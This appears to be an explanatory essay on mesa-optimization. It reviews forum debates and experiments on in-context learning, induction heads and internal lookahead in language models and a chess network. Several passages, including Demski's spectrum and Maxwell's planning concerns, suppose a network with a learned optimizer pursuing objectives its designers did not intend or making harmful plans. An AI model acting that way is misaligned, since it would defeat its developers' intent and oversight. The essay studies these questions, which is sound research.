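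Gwern had also mentioned in passing that a transformer may need more layers to do as much computation as a recurrent network, a limit that matters more for in-context learning. A recurrent network updates its hidden state with every example it reads, so a longer prompt gives it a longer chain of computation. GPT-3 has 96 layers regardless of prompt length, so it may not be able to run a learning method that needs a thousand sequential steps. Another commenter suggested that the big practical difference is control, since a network can control what it stores in a recurrent memory but not the text it is given. This is true of the prompt, but the model's own output also becomes part of its input, and the model could in principle use it to keep notes.

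### Learning a task or recognizing it

Lack of memory, then, was a weak reason to dismiss in-context learning in GPT-3. Demski's stronger objection, which also applied to the bandit network, was that a system can improve during use simply because it has learned a good probability distribution. In his example, rainy days tend to come in streaks, and a streak becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts. A predictor with fixed weights that has learned this pattern will give rain a higher probability after each consecutive rainy day, so its forecasts will improve over a run of rainy days as if it were learning about rain from examples.

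A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a predictor reads weather logs from two kinds of town, which are equally common. In steady towns, each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9, and in changeable towns with probability 0.5. Before it has seen any changes or repeats, the predictor should give a repeat a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. After five repeats in a row, the probability that the town is steady is

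0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) = 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.031) ≈ 0.95

and the probability of another repeat rises to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88. The log loss for a repeat falls from 0.36 to 0.13. The predictor has done better after five examples by applying one fixed formula, the same one that inferred what the customer with the broken kettle wanted. At no point did it compare possible forecasts against an objective.

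Demski then considered weather whose patterns keep changing. Rain might alternate with sun for a while, then follow a cycle of two wet days and one dry. A good predictor has to handle so many patterns that it starts to resemble a general learning algorithm. At some point, training may find a general way of adapting more easily than it can store every pattern separately. Demski allowed that this might count as learned optimization.

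Later theory supports the idea that both descriptions can apply to the same system. *Meta-learned models of cognition* (2023), which Botvinick co-wrote, builds on work showing that meta-learning can produce Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, which make the best possible use of each new observation given what was common in training. The formula for the two kinds of town is a tiny algorithm of this sort that uses ordinary probability to learn from examples.

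The remaining question about GPT-3 was how general its learning was. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, argued that GPT-3 could probably already do arithmetic before it saw the examples in its prompt, and that it used them only to identify arithmetic as the task. People came to call this task location. It fits the quiz scores well but is less convincing for the scrambled words, although the training text may have contained plenty of words with stray characters.

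Demski found the boundary very fuzzy. GPT-3 could write literary parodies of Harry Potter after a minimal demonstration, which looked like a new task. But it drew heavily on what it had already learned about the books and other authors' styles, and he did not think it could have picked up the same task in an alien language. He leaned towards reserving the term "mesa-learner" for a system with a general-purpose learning algorithm, rather than one with a very good model of its training data. He was unsure whether GPT-3 qualified and said he had no idea whether the bandit network did.

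### Hubinger, Shah and Mikulik

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, agreed with Demski that an inner learner in a text predictor could be just as agentic as one in a reinforcement learning system. He wrote that language modelling "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers". In a separate exchange about terms, he kept to the search-based definition and said that a bag of heuristics would probably not count. His remark about language modelling is therefore best read as a claim that training on the task might produce mesa-optimizers, though the few-shot scores did not show that it had done so.

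Hubinger also argued that some of the learning has to happen inside the model. If no fast method can choose good actions in a task without performing some operation, such as working out which slot machine pays best, then either the model or the training process must perform it. But the training process adjusts the model only after the model has acted, which is too late to help with that action. So a model that acts well must perform the operation itself.

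Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the bandit result should not have surprised anyone. In a comment on the post about Botvinick, he called it "extremely basic RL theory". When a player does not know the odds, the best policy (a rule for choosing actions from observations) has to depend on what has happened so far, so a well-trained network will explore first and then exploit what it finds. He compared this with a network that plays the video game Pong and looks at where the ball is before moving its paddle. In his view, people called the bandit network's behaviour a learning algorithm only because researchers had already written learning algorithms for bandit problems. He thought the result was almost no evidence that a network's weights encode a search. If "learning" meant only that a system adapts without changes to its weights, he could not imagine an intelligent system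 that did not learn.

Shah was right about search, and Demski said he had meant to make the same point. They differed over what else followed. Demski saw a spectrum from a Pong player that watches the ball to a system that can learn almost anything from its inputs. The further along it a system is, the less its training data constrain what it does, and the more room it has to competently pursue something its designers did not intend. He revised his essay to say that the bandit result was only a small amount of evidence, but thinking about the spectrum had still made him expect such problems more than before, when he had thought of them as a black swan. Shah found the reasoning fair and wondered how anyone could have thought about it differently.

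Vlad Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, thought that much of the disagreement came from the word "learning". In comments on the Alignment Forum, he proposed that people stop using it or reserve it for changes to a model's weights. He also doubted Hubinger's argument because, to him, learning suggested a lasting change, and if a change lasts beyond a single step, the training process has time to make it instead of the model. He asked for a task that required a model to learn within one step.

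Hubinger answered with the example of language modelling, where a model has to learn from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. Mikulik conceded that he had not thought hard enough about this case. He imagined giving a future GPT some new mathematical definitions and asking it for original proofs, which would certainly require learning in the everyday sense. But he still saw no reason to think a model would need an inner reinforcement learning algorithm for this. Hubinger's argument shows that a good predictor must extract information from its prompt, but the weather formula also does that, and it doesn't search for anything.

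## Experiments on what in-context learning computes

Several different computations could have produced GPT-3's scores, so the scores could not settle the 2020 dispute. From late 2021, researchers tested three of them. A model might use the examples in a prompt to recognize a task it had already learned, copy patterns from earlier in the prompt, or run a learning algorithm that fits a small model to the examples. Only a network that runs such an algorithm would be a serious candidate for a learned optimizer. Some of the experiments used language models trained on ordinary text. Others used small networks trained on artificial text or lists of numbers, and their results may not carry over to models like GPT-3.

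### Recognizing a known task

Xie, Liang and colleagues worked out the mathematics of task recognition in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assume that every training document has a hidden concept that determines what tends to follow what. A short biography, for example, goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. The formula is the one for inferring a text's unknown author, with a concept in place of the author. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the biography concept becomes more probable, which makes "Polish" more probable after "Marie Curie was".

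Prompts are unlike ordinary documents, since no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, for the kind of document they studied, the prediction still becomes the best possible as the number of examples grows, if each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the misleading jumps. The proof assumes a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly.

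To test the idea, the experiments trained real networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in each prompt, a transformer with 29 million weights answered 60 percent of prompts correctly, and one with 115 million weights answered 85 percent. A recurrent network with 28 million weights reached 96 percent, so this kind of in-context learning does not depend on attention. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept. It also failed when the prompts used concepts absent from training, because the transformer could tell its five concepts apart but could not learn a new one from examples.

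Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, looked for task recognition in real language models. In prompts with 16 worked examples, they replaced the correct answers with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". A model that learns the task from the examples should do much worse on these prompts. They tested six models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on classification and multiple-choice questions. In nearly all of them, random labels lowered the score by 5 percentage points or less, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

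Other changes to the examples reduced performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered several of the models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when a model had to produce the label itself. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how the two were laid out. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, the models did not learn new tasks from their prompts. This supports nostalgebraist's suggestion that GPT-3 used examples to locate a task it could already do.

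The result has limits. On many of the classification tasks, three of the models did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not hurt them much. GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, lost nearly 14 points with random labels on one set of financial phrases. All the tasks used real language and familiar categories, and Min and colleagues note that models may depend more on correct labels in artificial tasks.

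If a model weighs hypotheses by Bayes' rule, its predictions should also be consistent with one another. In the example of the two kinds of town, the predictor first gives a repeat of the previous day's weather a probability of 0.70. This rises to 0.757 if the weather repeats and falls to 0.567 if it changes. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the new predictions average 0.7 × 0.757 + 0.3 × 0.567 = 0.70, the original value. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate it in cases where a Bayesian learner could not, which suggests that the Bayesian formula describes them only approximately.

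### Copying with induction heads

In a transformer, attention works through units called heads. At each position in the text, a head scores the earlier positions for relevance, then adds up information from them in proportion to the scores. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that one kind of head, the induction head, accounts for most in-context learning. Induction heads complete repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

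Suppose a story has already mentioned the Dursleys, which the model receives as the tokens "Durs" and "leys", and the text now ends in "Durs". The completion takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first "leys" now also holds the information that "Durs" came before it.
2. The induction head, working at the second "Durs", gives a high score to positions that hold the information "Durs came before". It finds the first "leys" and raises the probability of that token.

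The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models apply a looser version, in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. (A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.) Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads together, showed no such jump and formed no induction heads. When the architecture was changed so that a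 single layer could form them, the difference increased in one-layer models too.

The strongest evidence came from removing heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their full-scale models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational. Some other ability that appeared at the same time might have produced part of the improvement in in-context learning.

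*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports removing induction heads from language models while they predicted artificial token sequences. Performance dropped to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and fell sharply but stayed above chance in one with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how the heads form, using a simplified transformer and task, and found that the training time needed grows roughly with the square of the context length.

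An induction head finds an earlier match and copies what followed it. It has no objective and compares no alternatives, so a model could get much better at prediction over the course of a text without containing an optimizer. But Olsson and colleagues measured improvement across ordinary text, not accuracy on a task with worked examples. Simple copying also fits poorly with the results on random labels. A head that copied the label of the most similar example would often copy a wrong one, yet the models lost only a few points.

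### Learning new functions from examples

Researchers can rarely be sure that a task written in ordinary text is new to a model. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) by training a transformer only on numbers. Each training prompt used a new random rule that multiplied each of 20 input numbers by its own hidden weight and added the results. The prompt listed inputs with their outputs, and the transformer had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The transformer had 9.5 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3.

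Least squares, the standard method for this problem, chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error on the examples. Twenty examples determine 20 hidden weights exactly, so the method makes no errors from that point on. The transformer's error (squared error divided by the number of inputs) was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It could not have done this by recalling a rule from training, because even the closest of the 32 million random rules it was trained on would have given an error of about 0.2. A transformer trained on only 10,000 rules did about as well.

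The transformer had therefore learned a method for finding new rules, whereas the networks trained on five concepts could not handle a sixth. This fits Gwern's argument that a general way of learning becomes useful once there are too many tasks to store separately. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two experiments also differed in many other ways and the new linear rules came from the same distribution as the old ones.

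Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) asked in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* which method such a transformer uses. They proved that a transformer of modest size can carry out a step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. They also proved that it can carry out a step of an exact method for ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small weights. They then trained transformers on problems with eight hidden weights and compared the transformers' predictions with those of textbook methods. With fewer than eight examples, many rules fit the data equally well, so different methods give different answers.

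The best model, with 16 layers, agreed closely with least squares and much less well with a single step of gradient descent. The method that best matched a model's predictions changed with the depth of the network and the noise in the data. Large models approached the Bayesian answer, so fitting a rule and weighing hypotheses may be compatible accounts. However, matching predictions do not show how a network computed them, since many steps of gradient descent and an exact formula can both reach the least-squares answer. Akyürek and colleagues did find preliminary signs that the later layers encode the estimated weights.

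### A gradient step inside an attention layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, compared the networks' own weights with those of a known algorithm. They first showed that a simplified attention layer can do exactly what one step of gradient descent does. A small example shows how.

Suppose a prompt gives two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. The model to fit is y = Wx, and W starts at 0. The loss is the squared error summed over the N examples and divided by 2N, which here is (2² + 4²)/4 = 5. One step of gradient descent changes W by

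ΔW = (η/N) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With η = 0.2, this gives ΔW = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The loss falls to 1.25, and the prediction for x = 3 becomes 3. The correct answer is 6, so one step gets halfway there.

In the attention layer, each example is a pair (x, y), and the question is the pair (3, 0). The layer scores each example by multiplying its x by the question's x, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies each score by −y, adds the results and scales the total by η/N, which gives 0.1 × (−2 × 3 − 4 × 6) = −3. It adds this number to the question's second entry, and changing the sign of the result gives the prediction, 3. Gradient descent and the attention layer give the same answer because both compute (η/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ × 3.

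The layer updates the examples in the same way, so that each y becomes the error still left to explain. A second layer with the same weights can then take the next step:

| | Example, x = 1 | Example, x = 2 | Question, x = 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| After two layers | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |

The layers change the data instead of the model, so W never appears in this calculation. The prediction is still the same as if W had risen from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5.

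Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of this kind on random regression problems. Apart from scale, its weights closely matched the construction. Averaging the trained and constructed weights left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way when the inputs were larger than any in training. This is stronger evidence than matching predictions because it concerns the network's weights.

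The match was so close partly because the layer was so simple. Standard attention passes the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1, whereas this layer used the raw scores. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that this kind of layer can do no better than one gradient step, so successful training was likely to produce something close to that step. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues had to add an adjustable correction to the algorithm before it matched them. The match was worse with softmax.

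Text also doesn't come with inputs and outputs already paired. When the researchers supplied each x and y as separate tokens, a two-layer network appeared to join them by copying in its first layer and then take one gradient step in its second. These operations resemble the two stages of an induction head, and the researchers suggested that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

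### Doubts about gradient descent in language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the corresponding claim about real language models. They described in-context learning as "implicit finetuning", in which attention produces something like gradients from the examples and applies them to the model. They relied on an equivalence like the one above. A gradient step on a linear layer adds up products of errors and inputs, and simplified attention adds up products of the same form, so they read attention to a prompt's examples as a weight update. They also compared GPT's behaviour on real tasks with and without actual fine-tuning, and reported several similarities.

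The equivalence alone cannot support this conclusion. Anyone can rewrite a simplified attention layer as a weight update, even if its weights are random and it computes nothing useful. To show that the update is a gradient step, a researcher has to identify the loss it reduces. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) makes this objection, noting that the account specifies neither the loss function nor the dataset, and that real transformers use softmax.

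One critic also found the comparison with fine-tuning unconvincing. Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT for only one step per example, in the order of the prompt, and had changed only weights used in attention. Several of the similarities they listed followed from this set-up. The internal changes made by prompting and fine-tuning did resemble each other more than they resembled random changes. But both improve the model's answers, and two helpful changes may well have more in common with each other than with a random one, even if different processes produced them.

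The same critic had a higher opinion of the regression experiments but doubted that they explained GPT. Researchers had trained those transformers specifically to fit examples, whereas GPT-3 was trained to predict text. A regression prompt also contains all the information needed to answer it, while a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Spain with Madrid does not contain the capital of Germany. The examples could show that the prompt asks for capitals, but gradient descent on them could not supply the answer, which the model must already know.

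The criticism leaves open whether language models use gradient descent on prompts that do require fitting numbers. At the end of 2022, the evidence supported the view that small networks trained for regression use gradient descent, and that task recognition and induction heads both play a role in language models. Later theoretical work has not closed the gap between these findings. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) still questions whether plain self-attention is suited to in-context learning in general tasks.

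### The objective of an in-context optimizer

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) brought the gradient-descent account closer to ordinary next-token prediction. It proposes that training on sequences installs an optimization algorithm in the forward pass, and calls this mesa-optimization, a term from Hubinger and colleagues. Each new token can serve as the correct answer for the tokens before it, so a prompt needs no separate questions and answers. The hypothesis is that the network builds a small model of the current sequence and improves it by gradient descent as more tokens arrive. The paper concentrates on small models that are linear in their parameters and proves that simplified transformers can optimize a squared-error loss this way. Objections about linear models and simplified attention therefore apply here too.

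Whether such a network would meet the 2019 definition of a learned optimizer depends on how strictly one reads "search". A network that took dozens of gradient steps on W would be doing on a small scale what training does, and Hubinger and colleagues count training as optimization. A single step is a fixed sum that compares no alternatives, so it looks more like what Demski called control. The loss is also hard to locate inside the network. In the worked example, the layers store the remaining errors but never calculate the loss.

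Even a clear positive result would concern an optimizer with a very limited objective. The loss in the worked example fell from 5 to 1.25 because W moved closer to a value that fits two pairs of numbers. That loss has no term for the text that comes later, the person reading it or anything else outside the prompt. Such an optimizer selects a model of the data rather than an action, and the examples stay fixed while it adjusts W, so it could not reduce its loss by persuading a user to supply easier ones.

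A positive result would still refute the claim that training a predictor can never produce an optimizer that nobody designed. Von Oswald and colleagues have come close to showing, for regression, that it can, though in a network so simple that one gradient step was the best it could do. When the inputs were much larger than those in training, the optimizer's step size was wrong for the problem, and its predictions were inaccurate. The maze network with the wrong objective would have failed differently, by navigating competently to the wrong place.

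## Whether predictors plan ahead inside the network

In September 2020, John Maxwell argued in a LessWrong essay that next-token training would reward lookahead, or computing likely later words inside the network to choose the next one. He worried mainly that a network with a general routine for looking ahead in text might use it to plan in other areas.

### Maxwell's argument

Maxwell's example is a poem about cheese. Its first two lines end in "white" and "night", and the third begins "Cheddar is". The most obvious next word is "orange", but hardly anything rhymes with it. In Maxwell's imagined training text, the line ends with "marigold" and the next one with "old". A poet planning the next rhyme will avoid "orange", so a predictor that also looks ahead should give "marigold" more probability and have a lower log loss.

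Programmers already had an algorithm for avoiding such dead ends, called beam search, which runs in ordinary software outside the language model. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished continuations, say five. At each step it extends all five with every possible next word, multiplies the probabilities of the words in each candidate, and keeps the five with the highest products. Suppose a model gives "orange" a probability of 0.6 and "marigold" 0.02. If the best next line after "orange" has a probability of 0.001 and the best one after "marigold" has 0.1, the products are 0.0006 and 0.002. The continuation with "marigold" then ranks higher, as long as "marigold" was among the five kept after the first step.

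Maxwell then imagined a second predictor that runs beam search with GPT, looks at the first words of the resulting continuations, and mixes them with GPT's original probabilities. On the cheese poem, this predictor comes closer to the real text than GPT alone. Training might therefore move GPT's weights towards something like beam search inside a single forward pass. He thought transformers were well suited to this because beam search needs few sequential steps, and attention can pick out high-scoring items and pass them on. The number of layers would still limit how far ahead a network could look.

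He admitted that he didn't know how often lookahead helps predict real text, and that a network might find it easier to learn which words are hard to rhyme. As a test, he suggested building the combined predictor from GPT-2 and checking whether it gave real text a higher probability.

Maxwell worried that a network might reuse a general lookahead routine to make plans. For example, training text might include chess problems of the form "Black to move and win in six turns". The network could use the routine to search for games in which Black wins, and would then be planning although no one had designed it to. He feared that the same routine might end up making other plans, or searching for ideas that score well on some attribute associated with harm.

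He also wondered, half in jest, whether GPT-3 already looked ahead. OpenAI's interface did not seem to offer beam search, and perhaps the company had found that beam search added nothing because the model was already doing it internally. Gwern replied that beam search had never worked for neural networks trained to maximize the probability of text, since at least the small character-level networks of 2015, because it makes their output repetitive. In one published example, a model produced the same statement twice in a row, about not being sure of ever being able to walk with its dog. Other commenters pointed out that beam search helps in translation, where a sentence has a more or less right answer. Since the method also failed on open-ended text with networks that nobody suspected of planning, its absence from the interface was no evidence that GPT-3 planned.

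### The objection that the future is already included

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, doubted that lookahead could improve a good predictor at all. A simple case shows why. Say the text so far makes it certain that an article and a fruit come next, and the fruit is an apple with probability 0.5, a pear with 0.3 or an orange with 0.2. "An" goes with apple and orange, so

p("an" | text) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7

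A predictor that gives "an" this probability, 0.7, has an average loss of 0.61 (in natural logarithms). One that relies only on "a" being the more common article, and gives "an" 0.2, has an average loss of 1.19. The right prediction for the next word therefore depends on the word after it. But once a predictor has reached 0.7, repeating the calculation over the apple, the pear and the orange will not change the number, because of the martingale property that the prediction stays the same when averaged over the possible futures. Krueger concluded that a model which matches the true next-token probabilities would not benefit from beam search, though he allowed that estimating those probabilities in one forward pass might involve something like it.

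Maxwell answered that he was exploring this possibility in his essay. Nothing can improve a perfect predictor, but real predictors are imperfect during and after training, and he was asking which computations training would favour in them.

His answer is right, but it doesn't explain where the improvement would come from. Suppose the predictor that gives "an" a probability of only 0.2 has the right probabilities for which fruit follows each article. It gives "an apple" 0.2 × 5/7, "an orange" 0.2 × 2/7 and "a pear" 0.8. The continuations that begin with "an" add up to 0.2 again. Summing over every continuation always returns the predictor's original probability, however wrong it was. Beam search gives a different answer only because it discards most continuations and so favours openings with one very predictable sequel. This helps with rhymes, since poets choose words for what they allow next,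 but in ordinary prose it may penalize a word because many different things could follow it. To correct the 0.2, the network needs an estimate of the fruit that does not depend on its poor guess about the article. It might have one if the text had already described what was in the lunchbox.

In the same discussion, nostalgebraist argued that a network that must take later words into account need not do so by first computing a naive prediction and then running a search over it, especially when the search would use many weights for a small benefit. He also doubted that a transformer that had learned to look a few words ahead could easily extend this to long distances.

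### Byrnes's alternative and the GPT-3 test

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that Maxwell was right about the incentive but wrong about the mechanism. His example was the choice between "a" and "an", and he thought such cases came up "very frequently, perhaps universally". In his view, GPT-3 handled them with concepts that span many tokens, such as a sentence's idea, its cadence, or an idiom the text is halfway through. Training would reward the network for finding the right concepts and for choosing a word that fits them.

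Maxwell thought this sounded like a set of learned heuristics, which worried him much less than search because a network could not easily redirect them to a new problem. Byrnes then asked whether he would call GPT a mesa-optimizer if it considered several directions the text might take and chose a likely word based on them. Maxwell said the label mattered less than whether the planning would generalize to unexpected domains. Byrnes thought it probably would, but without a special planning routine. He argued that transformers tend to consider several possibilities in parallel anyway, and that text covers so many subjects that practically every domain is relevant to predicting it.

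In late 2020, another commenter informally tested GPT-3's choice between "a" and "an", concluded that the model probably did look ahead, and soon posted a revised version to fix the logic of the first. Such tests are easy to get wrong because a model that picks "an" without anticipating the noun, then writes a noun to match, will also produce correct English. The prompt therefore has to determine the noun beforehand. Even a well-designed test shows only that the article depends on the coming noun, which could result from a stored association between the prompt and "an". In 2020, nobody outside OpenAI could look inside GPT-3 to check.

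### Training that discourages lookahead

One of Maxwell's two proposals for removing the incentive to plan ahead was to hide words in the middle of a text and train the network to fill them in from both sides, as Google's BERT does. If a fruit's name is visible after a hidden article, for example, the network can choose "a" or "an" without predicting later words. Maxwell conceded that filling in hidden moves from a game between strong chess players would still reward planning.

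His other proposal borrowed the term "stunting" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The training program would skip any update where the network's beam-search version had given the correct word a higher probability than the network itself had. Maxwell considered adding a penalty for resembling the beam-search version instead, but saw that a network might then learn beam search to avoid its answers. He preferred to balance the updates so that, on average, the network moved neither towards beam search nor away from it. In his most ambitious version, engineers would train a separate program to improve the network's predictions through any kind of lookahead, keep the network from imitating that program, and use the two together in the finished product. The planning would then happen in a component that people could adjust. He recognized that the combined system might still make harmful plans.

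A commenter who had worked on language models for about eight months doubted that any of this would hold. The commenter argued that every training objective that rewards better predictions also rewards some form of lookahead, so a network that could not resemble beam search would learn a form that the comparison missed. The commenter had also found it hard to move probability from a model's most likely word to its second most likely, because attempts tended to spread it over bad answers as well.

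More recent work has tried to add lookahead. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trains a model to run its internal states several steps ahead before it outputs a visible token. The method beat standard next-token training on structured planning tasks such as Sudoku, which suggests that ordinary training leaves useful lookahead undeveloped, at least on puzzles.

### A chess network that looks ahead

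The best evidence that a network can learn lookahead comes from chess. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines tree search with a neural network that suggests moves. Its developers use a form of log loss to train the network to predict how often the search will visit each possible move. This network is very close to the chess predictor that a LessWrong commenter imagined in 2020.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without its external search. It has 109 million weights and uses one forward pass per position. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must take it, then gives checkmate with a rook.

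If the chess network looks ahead, it should represent the player's second move while it is still choosing the first. Jenner and colleagues tested this by making a small change to the board, running the network on the changed position, and copying its internal values for a single square into a run on the original position. When they did this in one of the later layers for the square where the second move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell, on average, by enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect from any square would lower it only to about 37 percent.

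They also found an attention head that often carries information from the landing square of the player's second move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero lowered the network's odds for the correct move by at least as much as a drop in probability from 50 to 18 percent would. A simple classifier could read the player's second move from the network's internal values with 92 percent accuracy.

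Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it processes more than one line of play. Handling several lines is closer to the 2019 definition of an optimizer than following one, but it does not show that the network scores them against an objective.

The network's lookahead can work normally without deciding its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's top choice in some middle layer but not in the final output. Tests like those of Jenner and colleagues showed that lookahead was working normally in these positions. The last layers had shifted towards safer moves, and 87 percent of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann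 and colleagues steered the network away from safer moves, it recovered 72 percent of the lost solutions.

### Rhymes and articles in language models

Leela learned from the results of an explicit search, whereas most text comes from people who plan loosely. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chat model. They approximated parts of the network with units called features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. When they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, it answered with a line ending in "a starving rabbit".

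Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. In the original couplet, the same kind of intervention had an effect only at the line break.

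Next-token training can lead a network to prepare "rabbit" at the line break, even though the next word is only "His", because the loss is summed over every position in the text. Later positions can use the network's internal values at earlier ones, so training favors weight changes that lower the loss several words later by storing a useful rhyme at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

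Later studies set stricter conditions for calling something a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future but no plan. They require an internal representation that causes a particular later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words before it so that it fits (backward planning). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) has a similar requirement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in the network where a researcher can read off the coming rhyme from places where replacing the internal state changes it. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) finds that future tokens are partly readable from a model's internal state, which is only weak evidence of planning by these standards, and that this signal falls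 off drastically with distance.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Byrnes's example in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. Features for the coming noun were active in the largest model before it wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of their failures. Most of the effect passed through other features that promote a particular article, so the "accountant" features did not simply happen to favour "an" directly.

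These features give the model an estimate of the noun that doesn't depend on first guessing the article, which the imperfect fruit predictor lacked. There is no evidence in the results that the model extends and compares whole continuations, as beam search does. The mechanism looks more like the one Byrnes described. It doesn't depend on chat training, since the base versions of the models did slightly better on this task.

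The same models planned rhymes much less than Claude 3.5 Haiku had. The 14-billion-weight model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, but it usually began the second line without having selected a particular ending and retrieved the required sound near the end. Hanna and Ameisen could switch it to a different rhyme in about 40 percent of cases by changing features at the end of the first line. The rest of the second line changed too, but the new words led up to the new rhyme no better than the old ones had. They found some planning over short distances, such as a "night" feature that became active before the model wrote "in the night". *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares a range of language models, describes planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku, so the extent to which smaller models plan rhymes is still in dispute.

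### Whether the planning transfers

None of these studies found the general routine that Maxwell feared. Leela's network only plays chess, so results from it cannot show whether lookahead learned in one domain carries over to another. Hanna and Ameisen compared tasks and concluded that the models' planning abilities are piecemeal. A model learns to plan where planning is common in the training text and matters for the loss, and it uses different circuits for choosing articles and for writing couplets.

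One of Hanna and Ameisen's comparisons tests fairly directly whether planning transfers between tasks. To continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is" instead of "are", a model has to anticipate the number 1. The base models could do the subtraction, since they gave the correct number even after the wrong verb. But none of them reliably chose "is", although the larger ones were good at choosing "an". A general routine for fitting a word to the one that follows should have worked for both choices. Only the models with further training learned to choose the verb well, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is because such training includes a lot of mathematics.

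This counts against Maxwell's version of the worry more than against Byrnes's. If a network learns to plan separately wherever planning improves its predictions, it could plan in many areas without transferring the skill between them. Both forward and backward planning increased with size in the Qwen models, and the largest one that Hanna and Ameisen examined internally is small by current standards.

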